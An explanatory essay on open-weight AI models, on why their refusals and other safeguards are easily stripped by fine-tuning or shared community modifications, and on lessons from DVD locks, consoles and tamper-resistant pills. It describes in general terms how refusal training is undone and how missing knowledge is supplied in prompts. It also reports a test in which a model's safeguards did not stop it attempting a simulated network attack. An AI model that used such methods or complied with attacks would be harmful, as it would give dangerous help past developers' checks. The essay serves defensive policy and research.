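# Designing AI models whose safeguards resist removal by determined user communities

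## What is a safeguard in an open-weight model, and what does it mean to override it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that a computer combines with a user's text to work out the model's reply, and anyone who has the file containing them has the whole model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are well-known open-weight families. Anthropic instead keeps the weights of its Claude models on servers it controls and lets users send requests to those servers. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model as well as run it.

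A safeguard is anything a developer adds, inside the weights or around them, to stop a model from giving harmful help. Overriding a safeguard means getting that help anyway. When a model runs on a company's server, users can try this mainly through clever wording, while the company watches and responds. Users of an open-weight model have the same access to the weights that the developer had on the day of release, so they have many more ways to override its safeguards.

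### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a program runs trillions of words and word fragments through the model, much of it text from the web, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next fragment slightly better. The model learns languages, chemistry and programming this way. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training.

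Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions. They also use it for refusal training, in which the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals and the model learns to decline similar requests. This training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a model that learned toxicology in pretraining still contains it after learning to decline questions about poisoning someone.

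Fine-tuning works the same way whoever does it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can continue training from where the developer stopped, using different examples for a different aim. Methods that train only a small set of added weights have made this cheap.

### What the developer gives up on release

CTC West Point, the counter-terrorism research centre at the US military academy, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's interface. The developer can see who is using the model and for what, ban an account, block a type of request, patch a fault or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate withdrawal with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later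 that year it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy but not the copies other people held.

Halting downloads cannot reverse an open-weight model's spread, though the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that doing so can still slow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, treats this irreversibility as a basic fact about open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders with the files.

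Users want much of the control that a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A hospital or a law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending documents to the developer, and it can count on the model staying the same. Researchers can study the model's internals. Casper and colleagues point out that after DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent groups could do safety research on a system close to the best available.

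Many people, however, use open-weight models through a hosting company. The host can filter and monitor its customers' use, much as the developer of a closed model does, but it has no control over anyone who downloads the same weights and runs them privately.

### Three kinds of safeguard

AISI's researchers group the measures available to a developer by location: in the model, in software around it, or in procedures such as audits and staged release (giving access to a few vetted users before publishing the weights). Procedures affect the decision to publish but do nothing inside a copy that someone already has. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) further divides safeguards inside the model into those based on refusal and those based on ignorance. Setting procedures aside, this leaves three kinds of safeguard: the model's refusal, the model's ignorance, and the software around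 the model.

**Filters outside the model** are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. Developers sometimes publish them with the weights, but an attacker can defeat them simply by running the model without them. AISI still considers filters useful because they can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated users, and save work for companies that want this protection in products they build on the model.

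**Trained behaviour.** Refusal is the main example. To remove it, an attacker must change the model's tendency to decline while leaving its knowledge and skill intact. This takes very little training because the knowledge is already in the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few harmful examples were enough to suppress refusals. Sometimes an attacker can get past refusals without changing the weights. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks in 2026, the model occasionally refused, but a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals.

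**Absent knowledge.** A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining (data filtering), or try to remove the subject from a finished model by further training (unlearning). An attacker then has to supply what is missing, either by training the model on the subject or by including the relevant text in the prompt. The second route is a real weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of its models' training data, but the models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Whether unlearning belongs under this heading is disputed, because it may only hide the knowledge. An attacker would then only have to uncover it, which is much easier than teaching it.

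Each of these three is harder to override than the last. Leaving out a filter takes no skill. Undoing refusals takes some further training of the model, or a copy that someone else has already altered. Restoring absent knowledge takes the right source material, which a person who knows too little to judge it may not find. Casper and colleagues think it plausible that models are limited in a similar way, so that a model ignorant of a field would be worse at searching the web for answers in that field than a model that knows it, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

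### Tampering, by accident and on purpose

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) distinguishes attacks that work through the text a user types from model tampering attacks, which modify the model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Tampering, then, is a change to weights or activations that weakens a model's safeguards. A user can also override safeguards without tampering, for example by removing a filter, finding a clever phrasing or pasting in a textbook chapter.

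Crude fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to every request but is no longer capable enough to help with any of them. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. A grader scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are, and the attack may not lower the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models they tested, some of which had special defences.

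Tampering also doesn't require bad intent. A company may fine-tune a model on its own harmless documents, to make it better at insurance claims for instance, and end up with one that refuses less than before. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering and distinguish it from malicious tampering, in which someone wants the unrestricted model and will use any method that produces one. Some proposed techniques protect refusals during fine-tuning or repair them afterwards, but they work only if whoever does the fine-tuning agrees to apply them. The insurance company would probably agree if it knew about the problem, but a deliberate attacker would not, so the developer's only defence against deliberate tampering is what it built into the weights before release.

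Tamper resistance is the amount of effort, in data, training steps, money or skill, that it takes to undo a safeguard by tampering. It is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical goal is to make the work sufficiently onerous. Researchers often report resistance in training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. This unit can make an attack seem harder than it is. Casper and colleagues observe that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether suitable training data is harder to obtain than the computing power.

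A measurement of tamper resistance also covers only the attacks that someone tried. Safeguards that hold against one form of tampering can fail against another, and nobody can test every possible variation in the data, learning rate, length of training and other settings.

### A lone attacker and a community

In much of the research, the attacker is a single person with a copy of the weights and a budget. That person needs hardware, data, the knowledge to set up training, and the patience to try again when the first settings ruin the model. Many people who want an unrestricted model lack at least one of these and would give up.

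A community divides up the work. One member finds a method that defeats a new safeguard, and another turns it into a tool. Others apply the tool to new releases, compress the results to run on home computers, host the files, and answer beginners' questions. The end user downloads a finished model, which takes no more skill than installing any other program. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for a harm. They also report that thousands of open-weight text models already have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

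When attackers share what they find, a model's resistance to the worst attack matters more than its average resistance. Hossain and colleagues report both, giving each model's harm score after the single worst attack and its average score across all the malicious attacks. They read the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might have to do. That matters for somebody working alone, who may give up before finding an attack that works if the model resists most of them. In a community, only one person has to find that attack, and everyone else can then use the result.

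If each person who attacks a new safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it, and a hundred people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With five hundred people it is above 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because people copy each other's methods, so a defence that stops a popular method may stop many of them at once. But members of a community also share their failures, so others can avoid repeating them, and they have time. The developer of a hosted model can patch it against new attacks, but the safeguards in published weights stay as they were on the day of release while attack methods keep improving.

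### How close open models are to the best closed ones

A community gains more from removing a model's safeguards if the model is more capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. The lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until the next strong open release. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best existing systems. The research group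 Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

In cybersecurity, where misuse is an immediate worry, the lag looks somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short, specific hacking tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so the higher figure is only weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

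A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the best closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in April 2026. That July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

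AISI treats the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

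## How do users override the intentions built into a technology?

A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is guessing who will use it and building its own view of proper use into the weights. Makers of lamps, cars and door locks do much the same. For about forty years, researchers in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other, have recorded what happens when users want something else. Nearly all their classic cases are physical objects, so they are only a rough guide to model weights, but they show why users overrode some built-in intentions and not others.

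### Scripts

Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist, supplied much of the vocabulary for this question in "The De-Scription of Technical Objects", a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). Akrich argues that designers cannot avoid making assumptions about users' skills, tastes and motives, and about what they will do with an object. Akrich calls building these assumptions into the object "inscription" and the result a "script" because, like a film script, it sets out roles and a space in which to act them. Some scripts are easy to read, such as that of a two-handled hoe from Angola, which suits a woman carrying a child on her back. Others become clear only when the object is used, and nobody may want the role the designer wrote, or users may invent a different one.

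Researchers therefore need to study both the designer's plans and users' habits. Akrich's method, which she calls de-scription, is to go back and forth between the user the designer imagined and the actual user. It works best when the two match poorly, for instance when a device breaks down or is used in a country its designers hardly knew.

Akrich also separates what designers build into an object from the notices, contracts and advice that accompany it. In an open-weight release, the refusals are built into the weights, while the licence and usage policy are accompanying text that a user can ignore without changing the model.

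### A lighting kit designed against interference

Akrich's most detailed case is a solar lighting kit, consisting of a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp, that French firms designed for poorer countries. A government agency wanted to promote new energy sources, meet what its informants described as an essential need for lighting, and help French solar cell makers find a market. The kit looked simple in Paris, and Akrich noticed nothing odd about the plugs until she went to Africa and watched people try to install and maintain it.

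The designers had made almost every part hard to alter. The wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so installers struggled to fit the kit to rooms of different sizes. The batteries were watertight, which puzzled users familiar with ordinary ones, who asked when to add water. Shops outside the capital sold neither these batteries nor the right tubes. The only light switch was on the lamp. Akrich's French original, *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (1987), explains that the lamp belonged high in the middle of the room, where people could not easily reach it. The contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year for repairs.

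The designers had reasons for all of this. Longer wires would have lost energy, and converting the kit's direct current to alternating current would have wasted much of the power. But direct current has a positive and a negative pole, and an electrician used to alternating current might connect the panel the wrong way round and ruin it. The designers sealed the batteries and chose unusual plugs to stop people interfering, and they left out a switch because it might have become a way into the circuit. Their client was the agency that would give the kits to foreign governments, not the people who would use the lamps, so they wanted a kit that worked whatever anyone did to it. Akrich concludes that the design left room only for a docile user and shut out the technicians and traders who normally keep equipment going.

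The strictest control was a regulator that protected the battery. A battery that runs too low wears out early, and an overcharged one can send current back into the panel and destroy it. The designers could have given users a meter and let them plan their consumption, but they did not believe that users would put protecting the battery before their own wishes. A larger system would have cost too much. They chose a device that cut off the current when the charge fell too low and restored it only after the battery had recharged. However, the device measured voltage, which is only a rough sign of how much charge is left. The designers responded to that uncertainty by restricting users further, with non-standard plugs that were also meant to make it impossible to bypass the regulator.

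In French Polynesia, an electrician bypassed the regulator that shut off users' current. Users thought the cut-offs were arbitrary and telephoned the electrician every time the current failed while they were watching television. Tired of going out in the evenings, the electrician fitted a fused circuit in parallel with the regulator. When the regulator shut off the current, the household could then restore it with the fuse and leave the repair until morning.

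Households with a grievance could defeat the regulator without any technical skill by telephoning an electrician. Communities that alter open-weight models divide the labour in a similar way. One large difference is that the electrician had to rewire every house, while someone who removes a model's refusals does the work once and others copy the file.

The kit's locks could also discourage legitimate users, and Akrich thought the main danger was that nobody would use the kit. She contrasts it with the small petrol generators that village youth groups used in rural Senegal. Nobody had designed these generators for youth groups, but the groups ran lights and record players from them, lent them to members and rented them out to neighbours, who paid for their own fuel. A developer who considers locking down an open-weight model faces a similar trade-off, because many people download open weights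 to change them.

### Programs, antiprograms and the price of enforcement

Bruno Latour was interested in what happens when a maker answers each act of disobedience with a stronger device. In a glossary they wrote together, Akrich and Latour call the conduct somebody wants a "program of action" and any conflicting plan an "antiprogram." The labels depend on the observer's starting point. A developer would see a community that strips out refusals as pursuing an antiprogram, and the community could say the same of the developer's refusals.

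One example is a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk. Some comply when asked, and a written notice persuades a few more. Then the manager attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and most guests hand it in because they don't want to carry it about. Keymolen, who retells the story as one about trust, points out that the guests had forgotten to return their keys because they were thinking about Paris. The weight therefore works on people who have no wish to keep the key, but a guest who wanted to steal it could take the weight off.

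Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, describes a case in which the user does object. He tries to drive without a seat belt but gives in after about twenty seconds of a warning light and a shrill alarm. He then imagines that engineers wire the belt to the ignition, so that the car will not start until he buckles up, and that he tells his mechanics to disconnect the sensor. The engineers respond with a belt that straps the driver in automatically when the door closes. The carmaker has to wait for its next model to make such a change, just as a developer of open-weight models has to wait for its next release.

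Every added layer of enforcement has drawbacks, as Latour shows with the example of keeping an institute's door shut in winter. The institute can rely on visitors' manners, which fail, or pay a porter, who may fall asleep. A strong spring is cheap and works continuously, but it slams the door in the face of anyone who doesn't know to hurry. A hydraulic closer shuts the door gently by storing the force with which each visitor opens it, so small children and frail old people cannot get through unaided, and people carrying parcels have trouble. When the closer breaks, somebody has to put up a sign to ask visitors to close the door.

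Latour's most elaborate example is a Berlin door key with a bit at both ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant can get the key back only by pushing it through to the other side and locking the door again. This design turned a request that tenants often forgot into something they could hardly avoid. To introduce it, landlords had to replace the locks, and locksmiths had to invent a special holder because the key poked holes in people's pockets. Latour concludes that "no artifact is idiot-proof", because a tenant could still turn the lock while the door stood open. The bolt would then keep the door from closing, leaving the building open to any passer-by.

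He writes about doors and keys as actors. Scholars of technology have not settled whether objects can act, as Brey (2005) notes in *Artifacts as Social Agents*. Either way, stronger enforcement tends to burden people who were not causing the problem, and it still leaves gaps for those who look for them. A model trained to refuse very broadly would similarly burden a nurse who asks about overdoses.

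### Configuring the user

Makers shape the user as well as the object. Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, describes this in "Configuring the User", a chapter of Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). Woolgar spent time inside a company developing a range of microcomputers and observed its usability trials, in which staff watched people attempt tasks with the machine and its manuals. He uses "configuring" to mean defining who the user is and setting limits on what that person is likely to do. The trials helped staff find faults, and also let them decide what counted as a sensible user and a correct way of using the machine. The computer's case marked the boundary between the company's own people, who could open it, and users, who were supposed to stay outside and rely on the manual.

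A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers limits users' access to the model's internals. Publishing the weights removes that barrier, because users can then inspect and change everything the developer could. Documentation, default settings and the chat software that most people install with the model still shape how people use it. Users who keep the defaults will meet the refusals the developer intended, but these influences do little to stop someone who has set out to remove those refusals.

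### Farmers who turned cars into engines

Kits and keys had fairly narrow purposes. The early motor car, which Kline and Pinch (1996) studied in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, is a closer match for a general-purpose model. Their approach, the social construction of technology, holds that different groups can see the same object as different things, which they call interpretative flexibility. Closure is the process by which one meaning prevails. Earlier studies had looked for flexibility mainly while engineers were still designing a product. Kline and Pinch found that it returned after the design had settled, among people who had already bought the car.

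Many rural Americans at first saw the car as a menace because it frightened horses and killed chickens. Some farmers dug ditches across roads or scattered glass and tacks on them. Manufacturers won rural people over partly by changing the product. Ford's Model T was cheap and stood high enough to clear bad roads. Kline, in separate work on rural resistance, treats such opposition as an ordinary way of negotiating what a technology will become.

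Farmers used their cars to power other machines. In 1903 a Kansas farmer advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker*, a farm paper, to block up the rear axle, run a belt from one wheel, and use the car to drive a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others powered hay balers, cider presses, butter churns and washing machines. These men were used to repairing steam engines and field machinery. Kline and Pinch argue that this competence, which farm men saw as part of being a man, gave them the confidence to open up a finished product.

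When the same paper surveyed seven manufacturers in 1906, six firmly opposed using the car as a stationary engine, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gears that let the two rear wheels turn at different speeds. The differential did wear badly when one wheel spun on a jack and the other stayed on the ground. This created a market for kits that avoided the problem, many of them by taking power from the front of the engine. Other companies sold these kits from 1912, and in large numbers from 1917. One such kit cost $35. Kline and Pinch also counted 22 companies making kits that turned a car into a tractor, most of them for between $97.50 and $350.

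Ford's behaviour changed with its product range. While it had no tractor or truck to sell, it printed pictures of Model Ts sawing wood in its magazines. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars into trucks. In 1917 it launched its own truck and advised dealers not to sell truck kits, and in 1918 it warned owners that altering their cars in this way would void their warranties. Sales of the kits kept rising in the meantime. In late 1918 a tractor makers' association asked the wartime government to ban the manufacture of tractor conversion kits.

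Kline and Pinch think the practice ended mostly because better alternatives appeared. Manufacturers redesigned tractors to be smaller and cheaper, and government loans in the 1930s helped farmers buy them. By the early 1950s, nearly half a century after the letter from Kansas, farmers had stopped using their cars to grind grain and plough fields. Kline and Pinch give Ford's warranty policy and its new truck some of the credit for ending the trade in truck conversions. Tractor kits lasted longer, and one company was still advertising them in 1940. Ford also had far more leverage over its dealers and customers than a developer has over strangers who hold a copy of its weights.

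### Objections to the script idea

Akrich and Woolgar both start from designers, and critics have asked whether this makes users look as if they only react. Oudshoorn and Pinch (2003) give users a more active role in their introduction to the collection *How Users Matter*, whose contributors study how people modify, domesticate, design and resist technologies at every stage from design onwards. On this view, people who alter models are developers of a kind, with aims beyond undoing someone else's work. A fine-tuned model may be better at Hungarian or at writing fiction, as well as less likely to refuse requests.

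Verbeek (2005), in *Artifacts and Attachment*, raises a related worry that if a script is whatever a designer inscribed, the concept will miss effects that nobody intended. He concludes that the theory can account for these effects, because Latour does notice them, but he thinks they receive too little attention. For example, a plastic coffee cup encourages people to throw it away, although that is not part of its function. Similarly, in the accidental tampering described earlier, a company fine-tunes a model on harmless documents and weakens its refusals, which neither the developer nor the user planned.

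It is harder to show that a design itself produced the effect attributed to it. The best-known example of politics built into an object comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that the planners of parkways on Long Island, near New York, chose low bridges to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. Akrich cites the case in a note as a successful exclusion. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed it in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999). He pointed out that the authorities already banned buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways, so buses would have stayed off them whatever the height of the bridges.

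If Joerges is right, people have credited low bridges with an effect that a traffic rule caused. People could easily make the same mistake with AI models. Suppose a developer releases a model with a new safeguard and a year passes without any known misuse. The safeguard may have worked, the model may have been too weak to help anyone do harm, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. To find out which, the developer would need to compare the model with a similar one that lacks the safeguard.

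Others object to the opposite exaggeration, that an object is whatever its users take it to be. Akrich herself complains that social constructivism "denies the obduracy of objects". The differential gear wore out regardless of what the farmer believed about the car, and the kit makers built a part that avoided the gear rather than persuading anyone to see it differently.

### When does a script hold?

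The cases in these works suggest four conditions, though none of the works lists them. Each condition could be false for a given technology.

A script is more likely to hold if every user has to do all the work of overriding it. Akrich mentions a case of Latour's in which the Paris city council, at the end of the nineteenth century, built metro tunnels too narrow for the trains of the private railway companies, which kept the companies out for seventy years. Knowing how to widen a tunnel would not have helped them much, because they would still have had to dig out every metre. A model file, however, can be altered once and then copied. If the first override takes C dollars' worth of work and each further copy takes c, then the total for n users is C + nc, or C/n + c each. Suppose that removing a safeguard takes $10,000 worth of work and that copying the result takes almost none. Among 10,000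 users that comes to about a dollar each, and making the safeguard twice as hard to remove raises it to about two dollars. So the difficulty of removing a safeguard protects a model only until somebody is willing to do the work and share the result. One way to test a safeguard is to record how long the first working altered copy takes to appear, and then how much effort the next user needs.

A technology's built-in intentions are also harder to override if the maker keeps supplying something users need and can see what they do with it. The electricity network that Akrich studied in Ivory Coast is the clearest case. The authorities would electrify a village only after it had permanently divided its land into private and public plots, and villagers accepted this because they wanted electricity and expected better schools and health care to follow. The company then had a meter in every connected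 home. In Abobo, a poor suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the share of electricity it billed fell from 93% to 87% in a year. The company could tell from this that people were stealing power, and it sent in agents. It could also replace faulty meters, including a type that customers could stop with a tap. Open weights on a private machine need nothing further from the developer and send nothing back. The condition can still apply where people use the model through a hosting company. One test is to ask what would stop working for the user if the developer disappeared.

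People seldom override a script that lets them do what they want. Hotel guests had no use for the key while they were out, and farmers stopped jacking up their cars once they could afford tractors. Copying does not change this, so it applies equally to open weights. If many people remove refusals because the model refuses harmless requests, a model that refuses more accurately should lead to fewer downloads of altered versions. Download counts on hosting sites could be used to check this. But even accurate refusals will not satisfy people who want dangerous help.

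Lastly, a script can hold because the object will not support the forbidden use, or breaks when someone attempts it. This is the only one of the four conditions that a developer can try to build into the file itself, so that every copy carries it. The developer can leave the dangerous knowledge out, or can try to train the model so that stripping its safeguards also ruins its general ability. Either method should be judged, like defenses against any tampering, by whether the altered model gives competent harmful help. The rural car suggests how such a limit might fail. The differential gear was an obstacle for a farmer with a jack and a belt until companies began selling a way around it for $35.

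## When have makers of other products succeeded in locking them against their users?

Film studios, console makers, central banks and a drug company have each tried to stop people from misusing a product they already owned or could easily buy, and all expected resistance. The studios' lock failed within a few years, while one console's lock went unbroken for more than twelve. The lock with the best-measured results was in a painkiller. It worked much as its maker intended, but overdose deaths did not fall.

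### DVDs and the single break

Film studios scramble commercial DVDs with a scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Every player had to contain the means of unscrambling every disc, which an industry consortium licensed to manufacturers. Some players were programs on home computers, where a skilled owner could examine them. Programmers worked out the scheme and published DeCSS, a small program that removed the scrambling. It helped developers who wanted to play DVDs on computers running Linux, a free operating system, and it also let people copy films.

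In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why one such break serves everyone. They used "darknet" to mean any informal network through which people pass on copies, from schoolfriends swapping discs to file-sharing services. They assumed that some users will always manage to get a mass-market item into a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people. A lock that stops nearly everybody can therefore still fail, because the few people who get past it supply copies to the rest.

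Biddle and colleagues call a system vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by defeating one copy can be used against all the others. Their main example was CSS, the encryption used on DVDs. A stronger design would make attackers start again on each player, but films unlocked on one player could still spread because they would play anywhere.

They thought some locks could work. Even a weak lock would be highly effective if people shared copies only within isolated groups of friends, though even sophisticated protection would be useless if people could share copies instantly with everyone who wanted them. Between these extremes, a lock's effectiveness depends on how fast copies travel, and a searchable global index of copies may matter more than the quality of the lock. In their account, CSS was broken very soon after better compression, storage and bandwidth had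 made films practical to share.

DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected, even though CSS failed. Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete with illicit copies on price and convenience, because a locked song is less useful to a buyer than an unlocked one. Programs that needed a plug-in security device had already lost sales to programs without one.

The law also supported the studios. Gillespie's *Wired Shut* describes how copyright enforcement moved from regulating copying to regulating the design of technology. Manufacturers had to build devices that would, in Gillespie's phrase, "effectively frustrate" users who tried to alter them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 then made it illegal in the United States to get past such a design. Its central ban is on circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright (quoted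 in Fiesler, 2020).

The consortium used this law against websites that published DeCSS or linked to it. The code spread anyway, on other websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts. Legal pressure worked better on targets that were easy to find. It removed early music collections from servers at universities and companies, and it effectively closed Napster, a file-sharing service that kept a central index.

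### Why some consoles held for years

A copied console game is useful only to someone whose console will run it, so console makers can put the lock in each player's console. Everyone who wants to play copied games then has to get past it.

For decades, console makers failed to lock their products against users. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk on the security of Microsoft's Xbox One, acknowledged that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. Intel and Nvidia, which made the original Xbox's main chips, would not share their designs, so Microsoft had to put the security system outside those chips (Copetti, *Xbox 360*). This allowed attackers to eavesdrop on it.

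Microsoft built a custom chip with AMD for the Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, and treated everything outside the chip as untrustworthy, including the hard drive and working memory. That design held for over twelve years. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026) reported the first major hack, which interfered with the chip's power supply. The researcher had to build new instruments to see what was happening inside the chip. Schneier, in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, called the hack an impressive feat.

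Even the "Bliss" hack of Microsoft's Xbox One is hard to share. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* pointed out that someone would have to turn it into a physical add-on and distribute it illegally, and that it would work only on the 2013 consoles because Microsoft had strengthened its later chips.

Engineering may not be the only reason the Xbox One went unhacked for so long. A blog post, *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), praises the hardware but argues that Microsoft's best defence was "making a console nobody cared enough to spend months on". Microsoft also let anyone register as a developer and run homemade programs on an ordinary Xbox One. Another Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate deterrent to hacking. Hobbyists who could run their own software legally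 had less reason to look for flaws that pirates could then use. The history of one console is not enough to show how much each factor contributed.

Most console makers also rely on updates. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which hackers exploit a flaw, the maker patches it, and hackers spend months finding another. To keep a console modified, owners have to refuse updates, which generally means giving up online play. Those who have already updated must wait for a new exploit or buy an older machine.

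The cycle now seems to be speeding up. An exploit for the PlayStation 5 that appeared around the start of October 2026 works on system software released as recently as July. Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants played a part but has no direct evidence. On 22 October a security researcher announced what was apparently the first jailbreak of Nintendo's Switch 2, made with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It let owners run their own programs and modify games, but switching the console off removed it.

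Doolan (2026) reports in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* that the app the jailbreak depended on disappeared from Nintendo's online shop. On 10 November, 19 days after the jailbreak was announced, Nintendo closed the flaw with an update. A modder Doolan quotes says people can still exploit bugs in individual games, but on updated consoles they can no longer use those bugs to reach the rest of the system.

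Console owners in the United States also have less legal freedom than phone owners. The copyright act's ban on bypassing locks has exemptions, which officials review every three years, and Hawking notes that the current list covers smartphones, smart televisions and routers. A console owner may bypass the lock only to repair or replace the disc drive, and must then restore the lock.

### Banknotes and the companies that make copiers

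Central banks depend on locks in products that private companies make. Many colour copiers will not reproduce a banknote, and some recognise notes by a pattern of small circles in the design. A group of central banks also developed detection software for image editors, and Adobe acknowledged in 2004 that Photoshop contained it. A user who tried to open a scan of a protected note got a warning instead of the picture.

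Biddle and colleagues had predicted that a similar idea would fail for music and films. The proposal was to hide a mark in each recording and build detectors into the devices that play it. They argued that customers would prefer a device without a detector, that people would learn to strip out the marks, and that anyone could replace a software detector. They expected a hardware detector to be useless within days of deployment, although buyers expect to keep their hardware for years.

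Banknote detectors share some of these weaknesses. After Adobe added one to Photoshop, people could still open the same scans in older versions or in rival programs. But hardly anyone buys a copier to copy money, so manufacturers lose few sales by including a detector. Central banks also need only a few companies to cooperate. A counterfeiter who gets past the software still has to print each note and pass it to someone who may look closely. It is hard to say how much counterfeiting the detectors prevent, because central banks were adding holograms and other security features over the same years.

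### The painkiller that users could no longer crush

OxyContin releases oxycodone, an opioid, over twelve hours, so a pill has to hold a large dose, up to 80 milligrams. Percocet, another oxycodone painkiller, holds 10 at most. People who crushed the original OxyContin pill got the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills it sold in the United States with a version that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the new pill whole got the same pain relief as before.

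Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, report that self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Some users shared ways around the pill's new design online, but these took so much time and effort that most people probably did not bother. The design did nothing to stop people from swallowing too many pills.

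Over the same four years, annual heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Two teams of economists investigated whether the new pill was responsible. Purdue had changed it everywhere at once, while state and federal authorities were tightening opioid policy, so comparing national death rates before and after the change could not isolate the pill's effect.

Alpert and colleagues used differences between states. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest. Their basic equation is

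Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × M(s) + ε(s,t)

Y is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the new pill. α accounts for lasting differences between states, γ for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, and ε for what remains unexplained. The key coefficient, δ, measures the link between earlier misuse and heroin deaths in each year, relative to 2009. It stayed close to zero before the new pill and rose afterwards.

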